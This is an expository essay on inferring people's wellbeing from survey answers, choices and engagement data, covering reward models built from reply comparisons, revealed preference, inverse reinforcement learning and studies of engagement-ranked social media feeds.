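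The results for status are suspicious. In the group's earlier study, students who thought an option would give them higher status were somewhat more likely to choose it, even after accounting for happiness and the other aspects. The two studies used different populations and questions, but people may care more about status when they picture a particular job than when they see the words "social status" in a table. Benjamin and colleagues suspect their respondents were reporting the preferences they would like to have.

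They admit that their main assumption, that stated preferences are an unbiased measure of true ones, is "surely wrong". Answers shift, for example, when one option looks more socially acceptable. They would still rather rely on what people say they care about than on what experts think people should care about. They add that someone answering a survey calmly may avoid mistakes she would make in the heat of the moment, so her stated preferences could be a better guide to her wellbeing than her behaviour.

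The index is appealing because it lets Ruth's own priorities, whatever they are, decide what counts as an improvement in her life, but following those priorities fully would require an impractical amount of data. If each of the 136 aspects had just four levels, Ruth would have 4¹³⁶ possible lives to rank, or about 8 × 10⁸¹. She also could not safely consider one aspect at a time, because losing her health might change how she compares achievement with peace of mind.

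Health economists have tried a much shorter list, the ICECAP-A questionnaire, which covers stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment, each at four levels. It has no separate item for anything else a person values, and it still gives 1,024 combinations, too many to ask one person about. Both projects therefore combine answers from many people to get their weights. Someone with unusual priorities then gets a score based on other people's priorities, which a preference-based index was supposed to avoid.

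Benjamin and colleagues anticipate much of this. Their index is meant for small changes from a person's current life, where one fixed weight per aspect may be a fair approximation. They pooled everyone's answers, but say governments should avoid doing so and could combine answers within smaller groups if individual surveys were too long. Grouping makes the survey feasible, but an unusual member of a group would still have the wrong weights. Fixed weights are also least accurate after a large change, such as a serious illness or the end of a long relationship.

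An AI assistant might do better, since it talks to Ruth every night and could learn her weights gradually, but that depends on what it can infer from her ratings.

### What comparisons between replies leave out

AI companies collect stated preferences on a far larger scale than economists do. To train assistants, they often ask people to pick the better of two replies to the same prompt. They use these choices to train a reward model that scores replies, then train the assistant to write replies that score higher.

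To get from choices to scores, developers often use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each reply A a score r(A), and assumes that the probability of someone preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

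Now add any constant c to both scores:

σ((r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

A constant added to every score cancels out, so scores of 2 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as scores of −98 and −99. A developer who wanted zero to mean that a reply left Ruth neither better nor worse off could not work out where to put that zero from any number of comparisons. Ruth might consistently prefer A to B because A helps her more or because A harms her less.

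The constant can also be different for every prompt, as long as people only compare replies to the same prompt. The comparisons then can't show whether Ruth got more from a reply about her sleep or one about her former partner. A reward model will still give each reply a score, but the comparisons don't determine the difference between the two scores.

A developer could add a reference point by asking whether Ruth preferred a reply to no reply. This would be useful, but it would still measure preference rather than wellbeing. Parfit's addict, for example, would prefer the morning injection to no injection.

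The size of a score difference is also easy to misread, because in the Bradley–Terry model it reflects how consistently people choose one reply over another, not how much is at stake. If 90% of people prefer a reply without a spelling mistake, the gap in scores is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. If only 60% prefer a reply that warns about a dangerous combination of drugs, because the rest don't notice the warning, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. The spelling mistake would count more than five times as much as the warning.

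Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, also object that comparisons don't record why someone preferred a reply, or how strongly. They analysed 1,500 people's written descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted the AI to express unpopular views. Two people who both asked for truthfulness could therefore choose opposite replies.

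### What people ask for and what they reward

Those descriptions come from PRISM, a public dataset that also records how the same people rated AI answers. Paid online participants, recruited in late 2023, rated from 0 to 100 how important it was that an AI's replies had various qualities. The average ratings were 90 for helpfulness, 89 for being factual and informative, and 54 for reflecting the person's own values. The participants then had several conversations with AI models. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

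Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used 29,347 of these ratings, from 1,396 people, to test whether people give higher ratings to what they say they value. They compared answers to the same message, so the person and the request stayed constant, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer.

Of all the features measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the alternatives got about 5.6 more points, with the other measured features held equal. Lists and headings were associated with ratings about 2 points higher, and refusals or reminders that the writer was an AI with ratings about 2 points lower. The survey had not asked about any of these features. People also thought longer answers were more factual and informative, but the study did not check whether they were. The typical answer was only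 57 words long, so the preference for longer answers may not apply to an assistant that now writes several pages.

Chen and colleagues next tested whether people who said they cared more about a quality gave it more weight in their ratings. They measured each quality by features of the answers' text, for example counting cautious phrases for safety, and numbers and capitalised words for being factual and informative. On average, people's stated priorities made no detectable difference to the weight they gave these features.

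The text measures were poor, so these results don't show that people do not know what they want. Factuality was measured by the density of numbers and capitalised words, which had almost no relationship with how factual people thought an answer was once other features were taken into account. People who care about factuality would have no reason to prefer answers that score higher on such a measure.

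The researchers therefore calculated how strong other participants thought each AI model was on each quality, and used that instead. With this measure, people who cared relatively more about a quality gave relatively higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. The average coefficient was 0.85, compared with 0.00 for the text measures in the same analysis, where zero means priorities make no difference. The relationship disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities.

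So people do seem to favor some of the qualities they say they value, at least as other people perceive those qualities. This evidence is limited because people tended to see the same models as good at everything and judged only the answers they had chosen. Perceived quality is also very different from benefit. An assistant that only got better at seeming factual would still appear to have improved, whether measured against people's stated priorities or by their ratings.

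Specific requests were more informative about specific features. After each conversation, participants could comment, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later conversations. Their ratings of the seven abstract qualities relative to one another did not show this. The coding rules missed most requests about length, especially indirect ones, so the result describes people who asked fairly explicitly.

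The results are less encouraging for an assistant trying to learn Ruth's own weights from her ratings. People differed in how much they valued length, and the differences seemed stable. But with a median of six conversations per person, the researchers could not estimate each person's weights well. Weights estimated from half of someone's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02 with weights from the other half. A model based on everyone's ratings ranked 65.8% of pairs of answers correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model without personal information raised it by 1.11.

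Ruth's assistant has many more than six conversations to learn from, so it might do better. It would still be learning to predict her ratings, and PRISM cannot show whether the answers people rated highly did them any good later. Other researchers have begun to test this in trials. Chen and colleagues recommend trying direct questions about concrete features, such as how long answers should be. Ruth could also tell the assistant to change the subject if she is still talking about her former partner at midnight. This request concerns her life as well as the replies, and she might give the assistant one star that night for honouring it.

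## What people choose: inferring benefit from behaviour

Ruth gives up nothing when she taps a star, but she gives up two hours of sleep when she talks to the assistant until one in the morning. Many economists trust choices like this more than answers to questions, because the person choosing has to live with the result. They also have a theory for inferring preferences from choices.

### Turning choices into a ranking

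The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference in 1938. At the time, economists explained people's purchases by utility, the satisfaction people get from what they buy, and critics objected that nobody can observe satisfaction. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Is The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable?* says Samuelson wanted a scientific theory of demand that could meet this objection. He therefore started from purchases, which anyone can observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea was to define preferences by choices and stop referring to mental states altogether, though most economists never went that far.

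The basic rule is that if someone buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they have revealed a preference for the first. Suppose Ruth spends $60 a week on cinema tickets and restaurant meals. In the first week a ticket costs $10 and a meal costs $20, and she buys two of each. In the second week the prices swap. Here are three bundles she might consider:

| | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
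|---|---|---|
| 2 tickets, 2 meals | $60 | $60 |
| 1 ticket, 4 meals | $90 | $60 |
| 3 tickets, no meals | $30 | $60 |

If Ruth buys one ticket and four meals in the second week, her choices are consistent. She could have bought two of each again, so her choice reveals that she prefers the new bundle. She didn't buy it in the first week because she couldn't afford it then.

If she buys three tickets and no meals instead, her choices conflict. In the first week she chose two of each when she could have had the three tickets, and in the second week she chose the three tickets when she could have had two of each. The weak axiom of revealed preference forbids such reversals. The strong axiom also forbids longer cycles, in which someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2022), in *Supplement to Preferences*, explain that researchers need the strong axiom because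 they cannot watch people choose from every possible set of options.

Ruth's choices can conflict without either being a mistake, since she may have stopped liking restaurants. Consistency also doesn't show that her choices are good for her, because Parfit's addict, who takes the drug every morning, could satisfy both axioms.

### Sen's objections

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people sometimes choose what isn't best for them, even when they are neither confused nor addicted. In *Rational Fools* (1977) he distinguished sympathy from commitment. If a neighbour's loneliness upsets Ruth, and visiting him makes her feel better, she acts from sympathy and the visit may well be good for her. If she visits because she thinks she ought to, though she expects an afternoon at home would be better for her, she acts from commitment. A learner that treated every choice as evidence of benefit would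 infer that she gains from the visits in both cases, and might arrange more of them.

Sen also pointed out that what people choose can depend on what else is on offer. His best-known example is a polite dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. Adding an apple changes the guest's choice from nothing to an apple, which violates standard consistency conditions even though the behaviour makes sense. In another example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but goes home when offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because they have learned something about the host from the offer.

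People's choices also depend on their beliefs, which can be wrong. Suppose Ruth stays at home instead of going to her sister's party. She may dislike parties, or she may love them but wrongly believe that her former partner will be there. Only the first explanation is a reason to stop suggesting parties. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, notes that what researchers infer about travellers' values from their routes depends on what they assume about the travellers' options and information. A theory that infers benefit from choices therefore has to make assumptions about people's beliefs, even if it was meant to avoid mental states.

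### Welfare economics from choices alone

People's choices also conflict for reasons that have little to do with manners or beliefs, for example when they take whichever pension plan is the default. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) tried to build a welfare economics that allows for such conflicts but still relies on choices. They suggest that choices may be a proper guide to policy simply because they are choices, not because they are evidence of some hidden quantity. In a separate paper, Bernheim argues that attempts to measure wellbeing directly, or to infer it from choices, face serious conceptual difficulties.

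Bernheim and Rangel's method separates the options from the circumstances of the choice, such as the time of day, the default or how the options are presented. One option is "unambiguously chosen" over another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. If the choices conflict, the method doesn't rank the two options. They prove that these rankings never form a cycle, and that every other rule that never overrules a choice leaves at least as many options unranked.

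The method can be very permissive, allowing conflicting answers about what is best for someone. Suppose a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing from a display of thirty. Buying nothing could be best for him, since he chose that when he had thirty flavours to pick from. Strawberry could also be best, since he chose it over each other flavour, and over nothing, when the decision was simpler.

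The same difficulty arises with Ruth. In the morning she sets her phone to lock at eleven that night, but when it locks, she overrides it and talks to the assistant. One could trust the morning choice because she made it calmly, or the later one because she feels how much she wants company only at eleven. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone cannot settle disputes of this kind. Asking Ruth which choice to follow doesn't help either, because she would have to answer in advance, and her answer would be another choice made calmly.

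To get more definite answers, Bernheim and Rangel propose setting aside choices in which the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, which isn't evidence that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel would identify such choices using tests of what people knew, people's later admissions that they overlooked something, and findings from psychology and neuroscience. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that repeated drug use causes the brain to misjudge future rewards when cues associated with the drug are present. They would therefore rely on what addicts choose when those cues are absent.

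One objection is that this evidence comes from something other than people's choices. Bernheim and Rangel accept this, but call using such evidence a mild modification, because every judgement must still respect some of the person's choices. This seems to understate how much the outside evidence matters. If an economist sets aside what Ruth does at eleven, he will conclude that sleep is better for her, and if he sets aside what she does in the morning, he will conclude that talking is better. Her choices are the same in both cases, so his decision about which to ignore determines the conclusion.

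Their test also covers only misunderstandings, so it misses cases where Ruth knows exactly how tired she will be tomorrow and talks anyway. Nearly all the choices of young children and people with dementia may be suspect, so Bernheim and Rangel suggest instead using the choices of similar people whose decision-making works normally. This may be sensible, but it infers one person's benefit from other people's choices.

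### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Computer scientists also try to infer people's goals from their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Here, the reward function represents whatever the person is pursuing.

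Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and computer scientists have arrived at very similar mathematics. Both often assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't, according to the formula

P(action) = e^(Q(action)/σ) / (sum of e^(Q/σ) over all available actions).

Q is an action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and σ is the amount of noise. With two options and σ equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for comparisons between replies.

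Google Maps has used this method to learn from 110 million trips which routes people prefer, and Rawat and Rust report that this improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But a route planner needs only a reward function that leads to good routes. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a system can imitate people well with the wrong account of what they want, but needs the right one if it is meant to understand their preferences.

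Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The simplest way to construct one is to set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This fits any pattern of choices perfectly, as long as every action has some chance of happening, but it only restates the behaviour on a logarithmic scale.

Other wrong answers are harder to spot. Suppose a learner's model gives a taxi driver ten points for the left turn onto a bridge and subtracts ten when the driver leaves the bridge. Ignoring discounting, the two cancel on every trip across, so the learner predicts the driver's routes as well as it would without them. If roadworks then divert the left turn to another street, nothing cancels the ten points for turning left. The learner still counts them as a reason for the driver to turn, so its predictions go wrong.

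Rawat and Rust describe several assumptions that remove this ambiguity. Researchers usually assume that people know how their actions affect what happens next, and that they discount the future at a known rate. The researchers then need to know only the reward for one action in every situation. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, for example, researchers assumed that giving up on a story had a reward of zero. Alternatively, researchers can watch someone in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. This fixes the rewards up to a constant, so the zero point remains unknown, as it does with comparisons between replies.

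These assumptions can be wrong without anyone noticing. If a learner assumes that going to bed has zero reward for Ruth, when in fact she dreads lying awake, the learner may fit her behaviour perfectly and still get every other reward wrong.

### One choice, several explanations

All these solutions also rely on the assumption that people are at least roughly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without that assumption. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is how the person turns those wants into actions, including all of their biases. An explanation fits if applying p to R produces the behaviour.

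Take Ruth's choice at eleven o'clock between talking to the assistant and going to bed. She talks. Here are three explanations:

| How Ruth chooses | Reward for talking | Reward for sleeping | Better for Ruth, if reward is benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Talking |
| Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Sleeping |
| Talks, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Neither |

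All three predict that Ruth talks. In the second row, the reward is the negative of the reward in the first, and so is the planner, so the two minus signs cancel. The same trick works for any planner and reward function, however complicated:

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

A friend of Ruth's might give a fourth explanation, that talking is pleasant now but makes the next day miserable, and that at night Ruth gives the next day too little weight. Suppose talking gains Ruth 3 points tonight but loses her 4 tomorrow, leaving her 1 point worse off than sleeping. If she gives tomorrow half its proper weight, talking seems to be worth 3 − 2 = 1 point, so she talks.

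More observation would not help to choose between the possible explanations of a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and they show that any reward function fits this behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, meaning a rule for turning rewards into actions. An AI system acting on such data has no safe policy, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible.

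Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the explanation. A program that contains the friend's account of Ruth, with all her wants and biases, can work out what she does by applying the biases to the wants. A programmer could then add a short instruction to give 1 point to whatever Ruth does and 0 to everything else, and to describe her as always choosing the option with the most points. The program would then describe a perfectly rational Ruth, and it would be hardly any longer.

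The same argument works whatever explanation the programmer starts from. The explanations in which Ruth is rational, always takes the fewest points, or wants nothing are therefore always nearly as simple as the simplest one available. Reversing all the signs in the friend's account also takes only a short instruction. The learner therefore cannot use a preference for simplicity to determine whether Ruth wants something or its exact opposite.

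Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is usually much more complex than these three, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, when it operates and in whom. For example, in one experiment irrelevant numbers had a larger effect on what people would pay for chocolate than for wine. This is a conjecture supported by examples, but even if the sensible explanation were fairly simple, its mirror image would be about as simple. The proof also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

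### What else the learner has to assume

People often agree when they judge what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as sensible behaviour, and that nobody could have learned these "normative assumptions" from observing behaviour alone.

For Ruth, a developer could make two such assumptions: that she chooses well in the morning, and that she gets nothing out of setting a phone lock except its effect on her evening. Her decision to lock the phone at eleven then shows that sleeping is better for her than talking, which rules out the first and third rows of the table. The second row and the friend's explanation both remain possible. Talking leaves her a point worse off in either case, so the learner knows what is better for her without knowing exactly why she does the opposite. If the developer had assumed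 that Ruth chooses well at night, the first row would have remained possible instead. Like Bernheim and Rangel's economist, the developer has to decide which choices to trust before using them to infer what is better for her.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, asking Ruth what she wants does not avoid the problem, because speaking is just another action. If she says at breakfast that she wishes she had gone to bed, a learner could explain this by supposing that she gets a reward for saying such things. Most people would believe her, but treating her words as a sincere report of what she wants is also a normative assumption. The assumption is very plausible, which is a good reason to make it openly.

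Researchers have mostly tried to make their assumptions about human behaviour more realistic, for example by allowing for people who put too much weight on the present. Skalse and Abate describe one study confirming that a wrong model of how people choose can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards, and that a better model reduces them. In another study, an attempt to learn the model from data ran into significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate don't expect any model to be completely right, so they work out mathematically which departures from the standard models a learner can tolerate.

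In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film before settling on thrillers. In one model, the person's choices become nearly as good, on average, as always picking the best option. An observer can learn from these choices which option is best, but generally not how much better it is, because someone who hardly ever watches romances may find them either slightly dull or unbearable. In the other model, the person keeps making mistakes, but makes serious ones less often than minor ones. An observer who knows how noisy the choices are can then use the frequency of the mistakes to work out how much each option is worth to the person, up to a constant.

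This second result is encouraging, but it depends on an exact rule linking mistakes to how much people lose by making them. Work on inferring rewards from several people at once has similar limits. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that it can be impossible to recover a player's exact rewards from two players' behaviour, and instead looks for rewards that lead to roughly the same strategies. It still assumes that some of the players are close to optimal.

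Researchers can occasionally be confident about what someone wants. Rawat and Rust mention a study that assumed professional tennis players wanted to win the game and inferred their beliefs about where to serve. An AI assistant, by contrast, knows fairly well what happens after Ruth talks to it until one in the morning, but not what she wants from her life. Even if it found out what she was pursuing, Sen's point about commitment would still apply, because she might be pursuing it for reasons other than her own wellbeing.

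### Paying for everyone to leave

Individual choices can be a misleading measure of welfare even when people know what they want and choose sensibly. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks.

The researchers designed the questions so that honesty paid. A computer generated an offer, and a student selected for the study would receive it in return for leaving if it was higher than the amount the student had asked for. Asking for more than they really needed could lose students a good deal without getting them a better price. The students first considered leaving alone, then leaving after the researchers had also asked the other participating students at their university to leave for money. Finally, they chose between keeping things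 as they were and having all the participating students leave, themselves included. These are the average answers of people who used the platforms:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Would need to receive to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Would need to receive if the others had also been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Would pay for all participants to leave, including themselves | $24 | $6 |

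Among TikTok users, 92% wanted to be paid to quit on their own, yet 60% were willing to pay for everyone to quit. For Instagram, the figures were 86% and 46%. Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid an average of $65 for the others to quit, which is more than its users would have paid.

Both answers make sense if the platform makes life worse for people who aren't on it. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 on average, since users would pay that much to be rid of it. Being the only one to leave is $55 worse, at −$79. Each student does better by staying, but the average student would be better off if nobody used it. In Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), *Product market traps in social media*, the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished did not exist was fear of missing out.

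A general dislike of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones, doesn't explain the students' responses. The researchers tested this by running the same experiment with map apps, which people can give up without feeling left out. Users placed a substantial positive value on having those apps around.

The exact sums are less certain. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may have valued the platforms more. The collective departure would have gone ahead only if the researchers had recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. They never did, though students in the Instagram experiment put the chance at about 45% on average. Instagram users were also more divided than the average suggests, since the median user still wanted about $10 to accept everyone leaving. The evidence of a trap is therefore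 stronger for TikTok.

Setting aside suspect choices would not correct this kind of error, because a student who stays on TikTok while her friends are there may understand her options perfectly. She is choosing between using the platform and being the only one who doesn't, so economists who treat her choice as a measure of the platform's total benefit are using the wrong comparison. A company can even increase demand by making life worse for people without its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that mark messages from Android phones on iPhones. The bubbles may increase iPhone sales by making other phones embarrassing to own.

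The experiment uncovered the problem by observing choices, but only because the researchers offered students a choice they don't normally get. A student can delete her own account but not everyone's, so a learner that watched her for years would never see her make that choice.

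## What people use: engagement data from deployed systems

Companies rarely pay people to stop using their products, so most of their data come from people who are still using them. Social media companies have used these engagement data for years to decide what to show people, and most of the evidence on how well engagement tracks benefit to users comes from their feeds.

A feed can show only a few of the available posts, so a typical ranking system predicts how likely the user is to click on, like, reply to or keep watching each one. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. The reasoning, a rough version of revealed preference, is that people can close the app at any time, so if they stay, they must be getting something out of it.

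People use social media more when platforms rank their feeds than when posts appear in chronological order. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence gathered at a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. In experiments in 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds in roughly chronological order. Over the next three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Several companies have run similar comparisons for years and found that people with chronological feeds were also less likely to keep returning. Whether the ranked feed is good for people depends on why they stay.

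### A model of staying too long

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will move it out of reach. Online platforms are in the host's position. The paper assumes that platforms want only to make their users happy, so greed can't explain their mistakes.

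The user in their model has two systems for making decisions. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 is reflective, and it decides whether to open the app in the first place. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is interested.
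- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to system 1.

A session has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W from each item. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs the user W. Therefore

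benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the benefit would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and that engineers keep making the content more moreish without changing anything else:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
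| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Engineers who could see only the middle column would think the product was improving, until the user abruptly quit. They could also have reached 19 items, with a benefit of 19, by leaving p at zero and raising q to about 0.95, which means finding content that stays interesting for longer. The length of a 19-item session alone therefore doesn't show whether the benefit was 19 or 1.

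Some moreishness can be good for the user if it comes with enjoyment. Suppose v rises steadily from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user then does best when p is about 0.68, with sessions of 12 items and a benefit of nearly 15. Engineers who maximised session length would raise p to about 0.95, where sessions last almost 30 items and the benefit is zero.

Engagement can be a misleading measure even when nothing is moreish. If a set of clear repair videos has a v of 3 and a q of 0.8, people watch five of them on average and gain 10. If the makers pad the videos so that v falls to 1.5 and q rises to 0.9, people watch ten on average and gain 5. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) argues, also without assuming impulsive users, that a system that maximises clicks can give people less benefit than it could, because a click doesn't show how much someone values an item.

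Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement works well when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, if every item is worth between 1.9 and 2.1, moreishness (p) is never above 0.1 and the best sessions last ten items, then maximising session length reduces the user's benefit by at most about 2.2, out of around 10. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

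The model assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It also assumes that system 2 correctly predicts how the session will go, which is why the user quits as soon as the benefit falls below zero. Someone who always expects to stay for ten minutes but always stays longer would keep opening the app despite being worse off for it.

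### Separating long sessions from good ones

A company could learn more by asking people how long they had meant to stay. In the fourth row of the table, they would want 10 items and see 19. The 9 extra items equal p/(1 − p), so p is 0.9. The company could also look at how many people open the app. If sessions get longer while fewer people open it, the content is probably becoming more moreish.

Or it could interrupt people. A break gives system 2 a chance to take over, so if many users leave as soon as one appears, they were probably staying on impulse. Under the model, Ruth's overriding the phone lock at eleven would be a sign that she still wants the conversation on reflection. But her choice in the morning suggests otherwise, and the model has only one reflective system to which both choices can be attributed.

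Some evidence suggests that returning to a service is a better sign of its value to users than clicking. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People enjoyed the first kind more and were more likely to choose them, so a company that counted clicks would have favored them. But people felt that the second kind made better use of their time, and they were more willing to pay for that service and more inclined to use it again.

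### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

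Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the ranking selected to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the political tweets it selected were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and people liked them less, by 0.18. Across all topics, the tweets it selected were also more partisan and more hostile towards the other political side, both by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17.

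Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. Use and stated preference therefore conflicted for political tweets but roughly agreed for tweets in general. The ranked tweets made readers feel happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The researchers then used each person's answers to re-rank the roughly twenty tweets, and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. The new feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced the hostility without filling the feed with opinions the reader agreed with.

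The re-ranked feed may have contained few civil tweets from political opponents, because it was drawn from only twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement. The participants were also younger than Twitter users generally and more often Democrats. And the audit compares engagement with another proxy for wellbeing, since people may be better off for having read an opponent's argument that they didn't want to read.

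### Values, replies and the feed on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, measured people's values instead of their opinions of particular posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from their main "For You" feed and from the accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

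The researchers ranked values by how much each raised the chance that a post from a followed account would reach the "For You" feed. They then correlated this ranking with each person's own. People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the correlation between their values and those the feed amplified was −0.15. The feed tended to promote posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and to demote posts about caring for others.

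The results differed by party, and also by what people did with a post:

| Correlation with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the feed amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values the feed amplified, in a second study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

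Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and that the ranking system treats those replies as a sign of interest and shows Democrats more such posts. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but according to code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The data on people's own engagement came from 149 participants and 961 actions, of which perhaps 65 were replies. The researchers did not change anyone's feed, and they say that others still need to test the mechanism causally. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, a summary for the public, goes further than the data by reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with. People's likes and reposts, which are much more common than replies, mostly matched their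 values.

The company may also have changed the system since. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying the ranking no longer favours replies in this way. Bier said that the company had given predicted replies to friends' posts fifteen times more weight, and that this had reduced "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. A simple count doesn't distinguish replies to friends from replies to enemies. If Bier is right, the earlier problem came largely from how the company had interpreted replies.

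### Would a kinder feed make people better off?

Hostile posts that hold people's attention may not be purely harmful to them. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. For some of them, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression in this group worsened by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the others, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect.

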